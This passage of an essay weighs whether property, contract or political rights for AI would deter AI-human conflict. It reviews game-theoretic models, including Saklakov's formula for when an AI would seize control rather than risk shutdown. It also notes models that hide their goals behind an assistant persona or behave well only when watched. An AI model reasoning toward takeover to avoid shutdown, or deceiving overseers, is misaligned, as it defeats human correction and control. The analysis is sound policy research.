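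Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the model has goals beyond those of the assistant character. The underlying model might have goals of its own and play the assistant only because that serves them. People who had come to trust the character would then be misled about the model's actual goals.

People seem to treat AI opponents differently from human ones. In a study Teo cites, people played a game in which the winner is whoever guesses closest to a set fraction of the average guess. They chose lower numbers, closer to the theoretical solution, when playing against language models, which suggests they expected the models to be more calculating. But those players knew they were facing AI, and a very human-like AI might make people forget that it isn't human.

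AI could make the same mistake about people. Kundu and colleagues found that models readily judge one another to be alike, and an AI trained on human writing might assume that humans share its idea of a fair deal or an obvious stopping point. It might then take their failure to respect it as a deliberate attack. Testing people and AI separately would not reveal this mistake. In Nottingham, people agreed with one another about money, and models often agreed on chocolate, so each group could have thought its answer was obvious until they played together.

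## Would property and contract rights give AI a stake in peace?

Humans could give an AI something to lose instead of changing its character. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose that AI systems strong enough to threaten humans should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as corporations already do. The proposal is meant to protect people, and it depends on how AI responds to incentives, not on whether AI can feel anything.

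### Why an AI that someone owns might fight

Under current law, an AI system belongs to the company that made it, which may delete or retrain it at will. The company would often want to, because an AI that shares 40 percent of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80 percent. If the AI resisted, the police and courts would take the company's side. The company benefits from a shutdown, but everyone the AI might attack in response shares the risk.

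Salib and Goldstein describe this as a game. For humans, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking complete control of it. For the AI, attacking means permanently preventing humans from pursuing their own goals. Each cell gives the humans' payoff, then the AI's.

| Humans' choice | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| Leave the AI alone | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

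Each side does better by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1000 instead of 0) or not (5000 instead of 3000). Both sides therefore attack and get 1000 each, though they would have got 3000 each if neither had attacked. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it depends on the order of the payoffs, not on the exact numbers.

The risk of shutdown can create a motive to fight even if humans never intend a war. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, imagines an AI that earns one unit of reward at every step while it runs. At each step there is a probability p that humans shut it down for good. The AI can instead seize control at a one-time cost C, give up that step's reward, and then run forever. It values a reward one step away at a fraction γ of a reward now. Seizing control pays if

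C < γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

The first term is the value of a safe future after a takeover, and the second is the value of continuing under human control. With γ = 0.99 and a 1 percent risk of shutdown per step, these are 99 and 50.25, so the AI gains by fighting if it loses less than about 48.75 steps of reward in the fight. A less patient AI, with γ = 0.9, would accept a loss of only about 3.74 steps, even if the risk were 10 percent. With γ = 0.5 and a 50 percent risk, it wouldn't fight even if it lost no reward by fighting.

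Under the same formula, the AI's choice depends heavily on how secure it is. If humans cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the patient AI would fight only if it would lose less than about 8 steps by fighting, and with no risk it wouldn't fight even if it would lose nothing. But if humans began to fear a takeover and the risk rose to 5 percent, the AI would accept a loss of about 82 steps, so their fear could make a takeover more likely.

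Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which is a poor fit for an AI that could lose a war. If a failed attempt meant shutdown, the patient AI facing a 1 percent risk would need roughly a 51 percent chance of success before fighting was better than living with the risk, even if fighting had no other downside.

### Why a right not to be harmed may not help

The obvious remedy is a law against deleting AI systems. Salib and Goldstein model one that still lets humans use AI for human purposes. If the AI obeys, it gets a payoff of 1500 and humans get 3500. The AI prefers that to the 1000 it would get by fighting, and humans prefer it to the 3000 they would get by leaving the AI alone, so in the model there is no war.

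This peace depends heavily on the starting payoffs. The law works by moving some of the payoff from humans to the AI. The AI needs more than 1000 to obey, and humans need to keep more than 3000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone. A transfer can therefore work only if an unanswered attack was originally worth more than 4000 to humans.

The AI would also have reason to doubt that the law would last. Humans lose something whenever they honor it, and they lose more under a more generous law, so the AI would find it harder to believe that they would keep honoring it.

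A contract in which each side only promised not to attack the other would be no better, because if the AI broke it by overthrowing humanity, no court would be left to enforce it.

### What repeated trade adds

Courts can enforce small bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time, and if either side didn't deliver, the other could sue. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful surprise attack. Unlike a ban on deletion, trade makes both sides better off, so both have a reason to keep trading.

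The other two rights protect what the AI earns. If the AI had no property rights, its owner could take the proceeds of every deal. If it had no right to sue, people could threaten to damage it unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of wealthy merchants of Jewish descent. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants, because they couldn't recover loans from debtors the Inquisition had imprisoned.

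The figure of 1,667 is less reassuring than it looks, because the model gives an attacker 5,000 in total however long it has already traded, as if it had to give back its earlier profits. A real attacker would keep those profits, so only the trade that both sides still expect discourages an attack, even if they have traded for a long time.

The calculation also treats a gain in the distant future as equal to a gain today. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this and say that discounting the future would generally just mean more rounds. That is true only up to a point. If each side values the next round at a fraction γ of the present one, an endless series of gains of 3 is worth

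3/(1 − γ),

which exceeds 5,000 only if γ is above 0.9994. At γ = 0.999, endless trade is worth 3,000, and no number of extra rounds will make it worth more than an attack.

How demanding this is depends on how much the two sides trade in a year. If a round takes a day, a γ of 0.9994 means valuing next year's gains about 20 percent less than today's, and most investors are more patient than that. If a round takes a year, the discount can be no more than 0.06 percent a year, and hardly anyone is that patient. Someone who discounts the future by 5 percent a year needs yearly gains from trade worth more than 5 percent of what an attack would win.

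The discount must also include the chance that trade will break down. Even a perfectly patient AI would prefer to attack if it thought the chance of humans ending the relationship was above 0.06 percent in each round. Patience makes an AI more willing to fight in Saklakov's model, where it expects humans to shut it down eventually, and less willing in Salib and Goldstein's, where it expects to go on trading. Contract rights would therefore give a patient AI little reason to keep the peace if it still expected a shutdown.

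### Would each side trust the other to keep trading?

Even if trade is the best outcome for both sides, each will still attack if it expects the other to. Suppose the AI thinks humans will choose trade with probability q. If they do, trading is worth V to the AI, the value of lasting trade, and attacking is worth 5000. If humans attack instead, trading is worth nothing and attacking is worth 1000. The expected value of trading is therefore qV, and that of attacking is 5000q + 1000(1 − q). The AI does better to trade only if q is above 1000/(V − 4000).

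Trade has to be worth much more than an attack to continue when the AI has ordinary doubts about humans' intentions. At V = 5,001, where trade is worth barely more than an attack, the AI would have to be 99.9 percent sure of those intentions. It would need to be 50 percent sure at V = 6,000 and about 17 percent sure at V = 10,000.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AI is still weak. Humans could still take everything it produced at that point, so agreeing to share would show that they were sincere. Contract rights can leave everyone better off than war would, but the companies that own AI would earn less than they do today. They would have to accept that loss now to avoid a danger that many of them may not believe in.

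Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AI rights too soon would do little harm, because humans would probably unite to withdraw them if AI did something frightening. This argument is also in tension with the case for early rights, since an AI could follow the same reasoning and might conclude that its property was safe only until the next serious incident, perhaps one caused by a different AI.

### Has trade kept people from fighting?

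Salib and Goldstein support their model with research on trade between human groups. A 2013 study of South Asia by the political economist Saumitra Jha found that former medieval trading ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than other towns between 1850 and 1950, and still half as prone between 1950 and 1995. Muslims in the ports had advantages in Indian Ocean shipping that Hindus couldn't easily replace, and local institutions developed that helped the two groups do business. The effect lasted for two centuries after Europeans broke Muslim dominance of the trade.

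Jha argues that trade helps keep the peace only under three conditions, according to a summary of his podcast interview, *What prevents Hindu-Muslim conflict*. The groups must supply things that complement each other instead of competing. It must be hard for one group to seize or copy what the other provides. And the more vulnerable group must be able to leave or stop producing.

Humans might meet these conditions at first but later stop. AI systems learn by copying what people do, and many companies want them to learn nearly every job. If AI became the stronger side, people could still refuse to work, but they would have nowhere else to go. While humans are stronger, the AI is the vulnerable party, and it can leave only by escaping its owner's computers, which developers try to prevent.

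The best causal evidence comes from a randomized trial. In *Valuing Peace* (2019), Jha and Moses Shayo report giving Israeli and Palestinian financial assets to likely Israeli voters before the 2015 election. Participants had an incentive to trade actively for up to seven weeks and received no political messages. Their votes shifted toward parties more supportive of the peace process. The Monkey Cage's *If you want Israelis to favor peace negotiations, let them trade stocks* (2018) reports that the shift in voting preferences persisted a year later.

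The trial is weaker evidence about trade with an enemy than it first appears, because Israeli assets had about the same final effect as Palestinian ones. That may be partly a coincidence, since the people with Palestinian assets were less engaged and Israeli stocks did better at the time. But Jha and Shayo don't attribute the result to a direct financial reward for voting a certain way. Owning assets seems to have made people more aware of what conflict costs the whole economy. If so, owning shares in businesses that would suffer in a war with AI might make people more cautious about starting one. The trial measured votes rather than violence, and it can't show whether property would restrain an AI, which might already know the economic costs of war precisely.

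A 1999 review that Salib and Goldstein cite found about twice as many studies linking trade between states to peace as studies finding the opposite. The count doesn't show how large the effect is, and some of the link may exist because countries that expect peace are more willing to trade. Britain and Germany were major trading partners when they went to war in 1914.

Knowing that peace would make both sides richer is also not enough to secure it. The Monkey Cage cites a Rand Corporation estimate that a two-state solution would make Israelis $123 billion richer and Palestinians $50 billion richer over ten years, yet the two sides haven't reached an agreement.

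### What could people sell to an AI that is better at everything?

Trade can protect humans only while they have something to offer. At first they could sell resources, such as land and computers, but once an AI had bought what it wanted, they would have only their labor left to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that, because of comparative advantage, human labor could stay valuable even if AI did every task better.

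They give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Her accountant needs an hour and charges $300. The lawyer is faster, but half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she is better off hiring the accountant. In the same way, an AI that cared only about finding prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers. It could do the maintenance better with robots, but controlling them would take computing power away from finding primes.

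A lawyer runs short of time, but an AI can copy itself, so it runs short of chips or energy instead. Whether it gains from hiring people depends on which is scarce. If chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, the AI can save chips by hiring people, who don't need them to live, and paying them in energy or medicines.

The argument fails if energy is scarce. Suppose a technician needs 100 units of energy a day for food, housing and transport, while a robot can do the same work with 20. The AI will give the technician no more than 20 units for the work, which isn't enough to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI in this position would want to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

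A shortage of chips may not protect people for long either, because factories can use energy to make more chips. Mohseni notes that Noah Smith, the economics writer whose argument Salib and Goldstein draw on, allows for this exception. If energy can become computing power, starving humans to make more AI could be profitable. Salib and Goldstein reply that a very capable AI might invent fusion power and end the energy shortage. That would help people only if they survived until then.

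### Mohseni's reply

Mohseni accepts that comparative advantage means humans can add something to what an AI produces. But unless the AI cares about humans, this protects them only while their total leverage, including the damage they could do, exceeds the share of resources they need. Similarly, most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, although they could still pull a plow.

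Competition wouldn't remove this limit. Several AI systems bidding for human help would raise its price, but never above what the help is worth to them. Competition among humans would push the price down. Mohseni shows that when an AI can buy the same input from several identical groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal. A coalition that controlled something the AI couldn't get elsewhere, such as chips, would do much better, but everyone outside the coalition would depend on its generosity for a share of the benefits.

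Mohseni's reply also exposes a difficulty with the repeated game. Salib and Goldstein say their cooperative result requires that nobody know in advance which round will be the last. If AI will one day stop needing people, trade will end. An AI that knew the date would have no reason to hold back once that date arrived. Humans who also knew it would have a reason to strike shortly before, and the AI would have a reason to strike before that. Uncertainty about the date would make cooperation easier, so very accurate forecasts of AI progress could do harm.

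Once humans have no leverage left, they depend on how much the AI cares about them. Mohseni calculates how much it would have to care if it needed nothing from humans and had all the bargaining power. Let κ be how much of its own goal the AI can achieve with one unit of resources. Let m be what humans would gain from one more unit when they are exactly as well off as they were before AI. The AI leaves them better off than that only if the weight it gives to human welfare is above

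κ/(κ + m).

The AI will keep giving resources to humans only while it values their gain more than its own loss. m is about 1.84 under the formula for human welfare that Mohseni uses, if AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. The weight the AI must place on human welfare is then 0.35 when κ is 1, 0.84 when κ is 10, and 0.98 when κ is 100. The exact figures depend on the units, but for an AI that can always use more resources, the required weight approaches 1 as its capability grows.

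That conclusion depends on the AI having goals it can never satisfy. It would also fail if humans improved their use of resources as quickly as AI did, in which case the required weight in the example would stay at 0.35. Mohseni doubts that humans could keep pace forever, because technology can reduce the land, food and energy that people need only up to a point.

Property rights might also affect which AI systems spread. Mohseni considers a population in which aligned systems leave a share of their resources to humans, misaligned systems leave nothing, and each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. Misaligned systems spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share aligned systems give away. If aligned systems give away 20 percent, and misaligned systems lose half their resources when caught, monitors have to catch at least 40 percent of the misaligned systems.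 An AI with its own money could pay for more copies of itself unless the law stopped it, so property rights could strengthen this selection effect.

Mohseni objects to relying on law because someone has to enforce it. If humans no longer have leverage, enforcement must come from another AI, whose attitude to humans then matters, or from a constraint built into the AI itself, which is a form of alignment. Salib and Goldstein disagree with Mohseni mainly about how long human work will keep its value, and neither side has data that could settle the question.

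### Would rights make AI more dangerous?

An AI that can own property could get rich and buy chips and data to improve itself, or weapons and political influence. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this risk but think rights would do more good than harm. They argue that if AI is weak enough for humans to control easily, some extra money won't make it a threat. If AI is moderately powerful, they expect a war if it has no rights, so at worst rights would delay the war.

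The delay could still hurt humans, because the AI might use it to grow too strong for them to defeat. Suppose war is 40 percent likely without rights and humans would lose half the time, so the chance of defeat is 20 percent. Suppose also that rights would cut the chance of war to 20 percent, but the AI would grow so strong in the meantime that humans would lose 90 percent of the time. Granting rights would then lower the chance of defeat only slightly, to 18 percent. If war were instead 30 percent likely without rights, the chance of defeat would be 15 percent, and granting rights would raise it to 18 percent. The case for rights therefore relies heavily on the claim that war is nearly certain without them, which follows from the payoffs that Salib and Goldstein chose. They acknowledge that other models of the starting point are possible.

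They would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid an AI to improve itself without human oversight, to get better at tasks that humans still do best, or to buy weapons or political influence. It could require the AI to record how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of itself. An AI with money and contracts would have a reason to fear fines, unlike one that expects deletion anyway. Courts could match the penalty to the offense, and bar an AI from certain kinds of business as they might bar a dishonest lawyer from practicing.

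Ordinary damages wouldn't be enough, since an AI that secretly bought chips might not have hurt anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would base the penalty on how much the violation helped the AI escape control. But if inspectors caught one violation in five, the penalty would have to be more than five times what the AI gained to deter it, and a court can't take more than the AI owns. No fine would deter a violation that put the AI beyond the reach of courts, so the duties would have to prohibit much earlier steps that are still small enough to punish.

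Humans could also make an AI lose more by attacking them. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off-switch that works only some of the time, or a system that could cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. Losing those chips would hurt an AI badly, while most ordinary computing could continue without them. Mohseni also recommends preserving the ability to inflict losses on AI, because humans will have no other leverage if AI no longer needs their work. Humans would have to build such a system while AI was still weak.

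A ban on buying political influence would leave AI systems with property but no say in how governments taxed it. Salib and Goldstein think this arrangement could work even if AI systems couldn't vote, because few governments tax foreign companies so heavily that doing business there becomes pointless.

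## Does a share in political power keep groups from fighting?

Goldstein would go beyond property rights and bring AI into democratic politics, either by making AI systems citizens of existing democracies or by founding a democratic AI state. He gives the idea one paragraph and bases it on the democratic peace, the pattern that democracies rarely go to war with each other.

The two versions need different evidence. Research on wars between countries is relevant to an AI state, since it would be one country among others. AI citizens would be a group inside a country, and Goldstein suggests that AI and humans might then relate like two ethnic groups, so studies of which ethnic groups rebel are a closer match.

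### How solid is the democratic peace?

Democracies fight many wars, but mostly against countries that aren't democracies. It is harder to show that democracy is the reason. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that a hidden third factor would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to explain the whole pattern. By this standard, the link between democracy and peace is at least five times as robust as the link between smoking and lung cancer.

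Critics have proposed that something other than democracy explains why democracies rarely fight each other. In *Polities and Peace* (1995), Henry Farber and Joanne Gowa found that before 1914 there was no reliable difference between how often democracies fought each other and how often other countries did. The difference appeared after 1945, when most democracies had a common enemy in the Soviet Union. The early record is weak evidence either way, because there were few democracies and wars are rare. If each pair of countries had a one in 1,000 chance of going to war in a given year, 500 yearly observations of such pairs would include no war about 61 percent of the time. But if a common enemy did keep democracies at peace with each other, an AI state and its human neighbors might not have one.

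Erik Gartzke argued in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that economic development, open financial markets and similar interests explain the peace between democracies, and that democracy has no further effect once researchers account for them. Allan Dafoe replied in 2011 that this result depended on leaving out some communist countries and the years before 1966, and on questionable controls for region and time. Dafoe's reply seems convincing, although it doesn't show that markets have no effect. If Gartzke were right, the property rights discussed earlier would do more for peace than the vote.

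New democracies may be less peaceful than old ones. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder reported in 1995 that countries that jumped from autocracy to mass democracy were about twice as likely to fight a war in the next decade as countries that remained autocracies. They think politicians who suddenly need votes are tempted to appeal to nationalism when courts, parties and newspapers are weak. Vipin Narang and Rebecca Nelson (2009) found that a later version of this result depended heavily on a few wars around the collapsing Ottoman Empire. Still, the concern could apply to an AI state, which would be a new democracy with untested institutions.

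Imai and Lo's figure measures how hard it would be to explain away a pattern among countries with human populations. A country of AI systems would be outside the data, so the pattern could be real and still not extend to it.

### Would the same causes work on AI?

An AI democracy would be peaceful toward human democracies only if it had whatever keeps those democracies at peace with each other. Researchers have proposed several causes of this peace, most of which depend on something about human citizens.

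The oldest explanation is accountability. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens will hesitate to start a war if they have to fight it and pay for it themselves. An AI citizen with a safe backup would risk its computing power or money but not its life, so accountability would restrain it less.

Accountability also requires citizens who can disagree. Suppose an AI state has 1,001 citizens, and each has a 40 percent chance of favoring war. If they decide independently, the chance that a majority votes for war is far below one in a million. If they are copies that always reach the same conclusion, the chance is 40 percent, the same as if one of them were dictator, so elections would do nothing to restrain the state.

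Openness might carry over better to AIs, because it doesn't require voters who suffer in war or a shared culture. Kenneth Schultz (2001) argues that an opposition party has a reason to expose a government that is bluffing, so other countries can take a threat more seriously when the opposition supports it. This could reduce the disagreements about strength and resolve that make bargaining fail. But it requires real competition between AI parties, and humans who can follow what they say. Following them may be difficult, since the investigators of the Hugging Face attack needed another AI to help them read the agents' messages.

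Other researchers emphasize shared norms. People who settle disputes at home by compromise may expect other democracies to do the same. In survey experiments by Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks (2013), support among Americans and Britons for attacking a country that was developing nuclear weapons was more than 10 percentage points lower when the country was described as a democracy. Respondents saw a democracy as less threatening and an attack on it as less moral. This is good evidence that the word "democracy" affects people, but the respondents were presumably imagining a country of humans. Someone who thinks AI is only a tool would probably see an AI election as a simulation and feel no safer.

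Democracies may also make more credible promises, because voters can punish leaders who break them and because laws take time to change. A treaty partner can expect next year's voters to be much like this year's, but an AI electorate could change far more quickly. Suppose 600,000 AI citizens support a treaty and 400,000 oppose it. If each opponent makes one copy of itself, the opponents win by 800,000 to 600,000, although nobody has changed sides. Retraining could also reverse the majority without adding any voters. A promise from an AI democracy would therefore have little credibility unless something else kept the number and views of its voters stable.

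None of these causes requires two democracies to be equally powerful, and weak democracies live safely beside strong ones. Most of the causes, however, require citizens who are mortal, varied and slow to multiply. The democratic peace is unusually well supported, but extending it from human democracies to an AI democracy is the weakest inference in the case for political participation.

### Which groups rebel?

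Research on ethnic groups is easier to apply to AI, because it concerns people who live under a government that others control. *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* (Cederman, Wimmer and Min, 2010) uses data that nearly 100 experts helped to compile on how much power each politically relevant ethnic group held in its country's government in every year from 1946 to 2005. The researchers then counted every armed conflict that rebels started in a group's name and that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year. The table leaves out groups that controlled the government more or less alone, since they had no one to rebel against.

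| Position of the group | Years observed, all groups together | New conflicts | Chance of a new conflict per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Some regional power, none in central government | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| No power, but no targeted discrimination | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Targeted discrimination | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
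| Runs a territory it has declared independent | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

Groups with a share in central government started a conflict in 0.33 percent of years, compared with 0.66 percent for excluded groups. If those rates stayed constant, about 9 percent of included groups and 18 percent of excluded groups would rebel within 30 years. Leaving out separatists lowers the yearly rate for excluded groups to 0.57 percent. When the researchers account for income, group size and past conflict, the gap widens, and excluded groups are about three times as likely to rebel.

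Groups with regional power but no seat in central government had the lowest conflict rate. The difference between them and the governing partners could easily be due to chance, since it is based on only 40 conflicts. But the result suggests that AI systems might not need a place in a human cabinet if they could run some of their own affairs.

For these figures, Cederman and colleagues measured control of the presidency, the cabinet and senior posts, including those in the army, rather than voting rights. A group whose members could all vote would still count as powerless if its leaders never held office. AI citizens who lost every election might therefore be in much the same position as the groups that rebelled most often. If the comparison holds, a share in running the country keeps the peace, and people would be far more reluctant to give AI that share than the right to vote.

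Including a group's leaders in government doesn't commit all its members to peace either. In Assam and Macedonia, splinter groups took up arms because they were dissatisfied with the deal on offer. Violent infighting also becomes more likely when many rival elites share power, according to Wimmer, Cederman and Min's *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict*. A government with a separate representative for each AI design might have that problem, which is another drawback of keeping AI systems divided.

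### Does exclusion cause the fighting?

Governments don't choose their partners at random, so the figures could understate or overstate how well inclusion prevents rebellion. Wucherpfennig describes both possibilities in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*. A government may bring in the groups it fears most, to buy them off. Inclusion will then look less effective than it is, because the included groups were the most likely to rebel. Or the government may shut those groups out to keep them from staging a coup, which will make exclusion look more dangerous than it is.

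*Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (2025) traced what happened in 15 major civil wars after the Cold War. In nine of them, an excluded group first organized to demand a share of power, and war followed. In the other six, earlier fighting had led to the exclusion. The study included only cases that ended in war, so it can show how exclusion leads to war but not how often it does.

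The nine cases do show that two kinds of government response made matters worse. Some governments repressed the whole group instead of just the people who were resisting. Others alternated between concessions and refusal, which helped the group organize without satisfying it. A government that shut down every AI system after a few committed a crime would be making the first mistake, and it might see no alternative if it couldn't tell which copies were responsible.

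*Who Inherits the State?* (Wucherpfennig, Hunziker and Cederman, 2016) used differences between British and French colonial rule to separate cause from correlation. Britain often ruled through traditional leaders, while France pushed them aside. Groups far from the coast therefore had a better chance of entering the first government after independence if Britain had ruled them, regardless of how inclined they were to rebel. Among the 167 groups studied, inclusion prevented more conflict than a simple comparison of included and excluded groups suggested.

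McAlexander, a critic, looked only at British colonies and found the opposite pattern of which groups got into government. Wucherpfennig and Cederman responded in *Pre-Colonial and Colonial Origins of Inclusive Peace* (2022) with a new test on 111 African groups, based on which of them had centralized states before colonization. The effect of inclusion was too small to distinguish from zero in a simple comparison, but the corrected estimate was about eight times as large and statistically significant. However, colonial history only loosely predicted which groups gained power in the corrected model, and the two researchers call the result preliminary.

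Wucherpfennig estimated the government's choice and the group's response together, for groups around the world. He found that governments do share power strategically and that sharing it still reduces conflict. The book *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?*, which he wrote with Cederman and Simon Hug, reaches the same conclusion. Together, the studies make it likely that exclusion causes some civil wars, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

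Whether this extends to AI depends on why inclusion works. Gent, who reviewed the book, describes two mechanisms: inclusion reduces grievances and builds confidence between groups. Some researchers suspect that AI may learn resentment from human writing, in which case it might have grievances, but an AI without resentment wouldn't need to be placated. Confidence comes from seeing how a partner behaves over time, which is less useful with an AI that behaves well only when it detects that someone is watching. Models can often detect when people are testing them.

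Including a group in government can also put it in a better position to seize power, a risk that the rebellion figures don't fully measure. Philip Roessler found that rulers in sub-Saharan Africa often preferred a distant rebellion to an enemy inside the government. An AI with a post in the defense ministry would likewise be in a much better position to seize power than one with no access to the ministry.

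### Low status, fear and scapegoats

Goldstein worries that humans will treat AI as a despised group that deserves no moral consideration, and that relations between the two will then resemble the worst ethnic conflicts. He draws on research into why groups that lived together peacefully begin to fight. People become afraid when a familiar ranking of groups starts to break down, and violence is more likely when a group thinks its existence is under threat. Rapid growth in AI power could cause both fears among humans.

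Cederman and colleagues found that groups that had lost power within the previous two years were 5.3 times as likely to rebel as groups with a secure share in government. In Togo in 1991, President Eyadéma had to accept power sharing after long favoring his own ethnic group. He and his allies in the army launched a coup later that year, although they were still the senior partners. If AI gained a share in government, humans would be the group losing power, and they might react the same way. Goldstein doesn't discuss this possibility, but it is a good reason to make any such change slowly and with broad consent.

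Leaders might also use AI as a scapegoat to distract people from lost jobs. Goldstein compares this to the Falklands War of 1982, which some scholars think Argentina's military government began to divert attention from problems at home. AI could be an even more tempting target, because it isn't human and would be partly to blame for the lost jobs. He adds that people can take pleasure in the suffering of a group they see as outsiders.

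Votes might give AI some protection against this. In *Votes and Violence* (2004), Steven Wilkinson compared Indian states and found that their governments were more likely to stop anti-Muslim riots when they needed Muslim votes. The mechanism seems to carry over well to AI, since it depends only on close elections and a minority that could support either side. AI voters who always backed the same party would lose this protection, and the other party might win more human votes by campaigning against them. AI votes also wouldn't help much against leaders who, like Argentina's generals, didn't need to win elections.

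### The vote as a promise

*Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, 2000) offers another reason to share political power. European elites in the nineteenth century faced occasional threats of revolution. They could promise to share their wealth, but the poor knew that the promise would lapse when the danger passed. Giving them the vote was harder to undo, because it let them set taxes themselves even when there was no threat of revolution. Earl Grey, the prime minister behind Britain's Reform Act of 1832, said he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution".

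A simplified example shows when a vote is necessary. Suppose the poor would gain 3 a year forever from a revolution and value next year at 0.9 of this year, so revolution is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to them. Elites will pay them 10 in a year of crisis and nothing in a calm one. If a crisis comes one year in ten, a crisis payment now and the expected later ones are together worth

10 + (0.9 × 0.1 × 10)/(1 − 0.9) = 19,

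so the poor revolt. A vote that brought them 4 every year would be worth 40 and would prevent the revolution. But if a crisis came every other year on average, the payments alone would be worth 55 and the poor would stay peaceful without a vote. A group that is often dangerous can rely on elites to keep paying. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why Germany, where workers were well organized, built a welfare state before it became a full democracy.

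The historical evidence partly supports the view that elites extend the vote to prevent revolt. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck (2015) found that English constituencies close to the rural riots of 1830 and 1831 were more likely to elect reformers. But Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argue that many British elites wanted a wider franchise even without a threat of revolt, because it would push politicians to spend on public services instead of favors. Elites can also take the vote back. In Louisiana, 130,334 Black voters were registered in 1896 and only 1,342 in 1904, after the state changed its voting rules. The vote was a weak guarantee there because the people who wanted to remove it controlled the state.

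AI systems would be in a similar position while humans could still switch them off. The argument applies best to an AI whose power is temporary, such as a model that will be dangerous only until its developer replaces it. That model would have a reason to act before its replacement arrived, and a lasting vote might persuade it to wait. But the vote would be worth something only if the model kept running or its successors shared its goals.

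By contrast, an AI population that was growing steadily stronger could expect humans to keep their promises because, like Germany's workers, it would remain a threat. Humans would then need a guarantee, and letting AI vote would not provide one, because it would give more power to the side that was already gaining it. Adam Przeworski (1991) argues that the losers of an election accept the result when they expect to do better by competing again than by rebelling. An AI that could easily win a war would have little reason to accept an election defeat.

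Wucherpfennig's model shows how the price of peace would rise. A group that has a probability p of winning a civil war, and would lose c by fighting one, expects p − c from war. It accepts a share x of power only if

Ωx ≥ p − c,

where Ω runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the group can trust the government to keep its word. With c = 0.2 and complete trust, an AI with a 40 percent chance of winning would accept a fifth of the power. If it trusted the government only halfway, it would demand two-fifths. With a 90 percent chance of winning, it would demand at least 70 percent even with complete trust.

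Fixed shares can therefore cause war as populations change. Lebanon reserved its presidency for Maronite Christians. As the Shiite share of the population grew, Shiite leaders increasingly resented the arrangement, and Shiites took part in the civil war that began in 1975. Ethnic populations take decades to change that much, but an AI population might do so in months.

A constitution could avoid Lebanon's problem by adjusting each side's share automatically. If the AI had a 90 percent chance of winning a war, humans would then keep at most 30 percent of the power. Humans who foresaw this while they were still stronger would have the same motive to strike first as any declining state. Peacekeepers from other countries have sometimes enforced power-sharing deals when neither side trusted the other. Foreign governments might do that for a deal between one country and its AI citizens, but no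 outside party could enforce a deal between AI and all of humanity.

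## How could AI take part in a democracy, and what would humans give up?

Goldstein doesn't describe how AI citizenship or a democratic AI state would work, but he imagines partial legal protections leading gradually to the full legal status that humans have. Milder arrangements are also possible, and some would be much easier for humans to reverse than others.

### Forms a political role could take

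Participation here means AI systems having a say on their own behalf. Many proposals for AI in politics don't involve this. *One Person, One Bot* (2025), for instance, proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that reads each bill and votes as its owner prefers, so the vote would still represent the owner's interests.

| Arrangement | What AI systems would get | Closest human precedent |
|---|---|---|
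| Citizenship | A vote each, and the right to stand for office | Naturalized immigrants |
| Fixed share | A set number of seats or votes, however many AI systems there are | Slovenia's parliament, with one seat each for the Italian and Hungarian minorities |
| Consultative voice | A hearing before decisions, but no vote | The delegate from Washington, D.C., who can speak in the House but can't vote on the final passage of a bill |
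| Human trustees | People who speak for the interests of AI | The two guardians who act for New Zealand's Whanganui River |
| AI state | Control of their own government and no vote in human ones | A neighboring country |

In the interview *Jeff Sebo on digital minds*, the philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguishes stakeholders, whose interests a decision should take into account, from participants, who help to make it. Trustees would treat AI systems only as stakeholders, which suits a river better than an AI that can speak for itself. Trusteeship would also do little to prevent a war, because an AI strong enough to fight would have to rely on people whom humans had appointed and could dismiss. Consulting AI systems would at least give humans some warning of what the systems objected to. But the ethnic groups that rebelled least had a share of real power, which consultation doesn't provide.

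Letting AI systems vote up to a fixed share of the total would give them some power but limit it. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) sets this as a goal for online organizations whose members vote with digital tokens. AI agents could collect votes in these organizations by holding tokens or acting as delegates, and the few companies that run the agents might then decide the outcome. Under the proposed rule, AI voting power must not exceed a fraction τ of the total, so if humans cast H votes, AI votes can count for at most τH/(1 − τ). With 100 million human votes and τ = 0.1, the limit is about 11.1 million AI votes.

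A separate AI state would leave human elections unchanged, but humans would give up control over what happened inside it, including how fast its population grew. The AIs could also use its territory as a base for war.

### When voters can copy themselves

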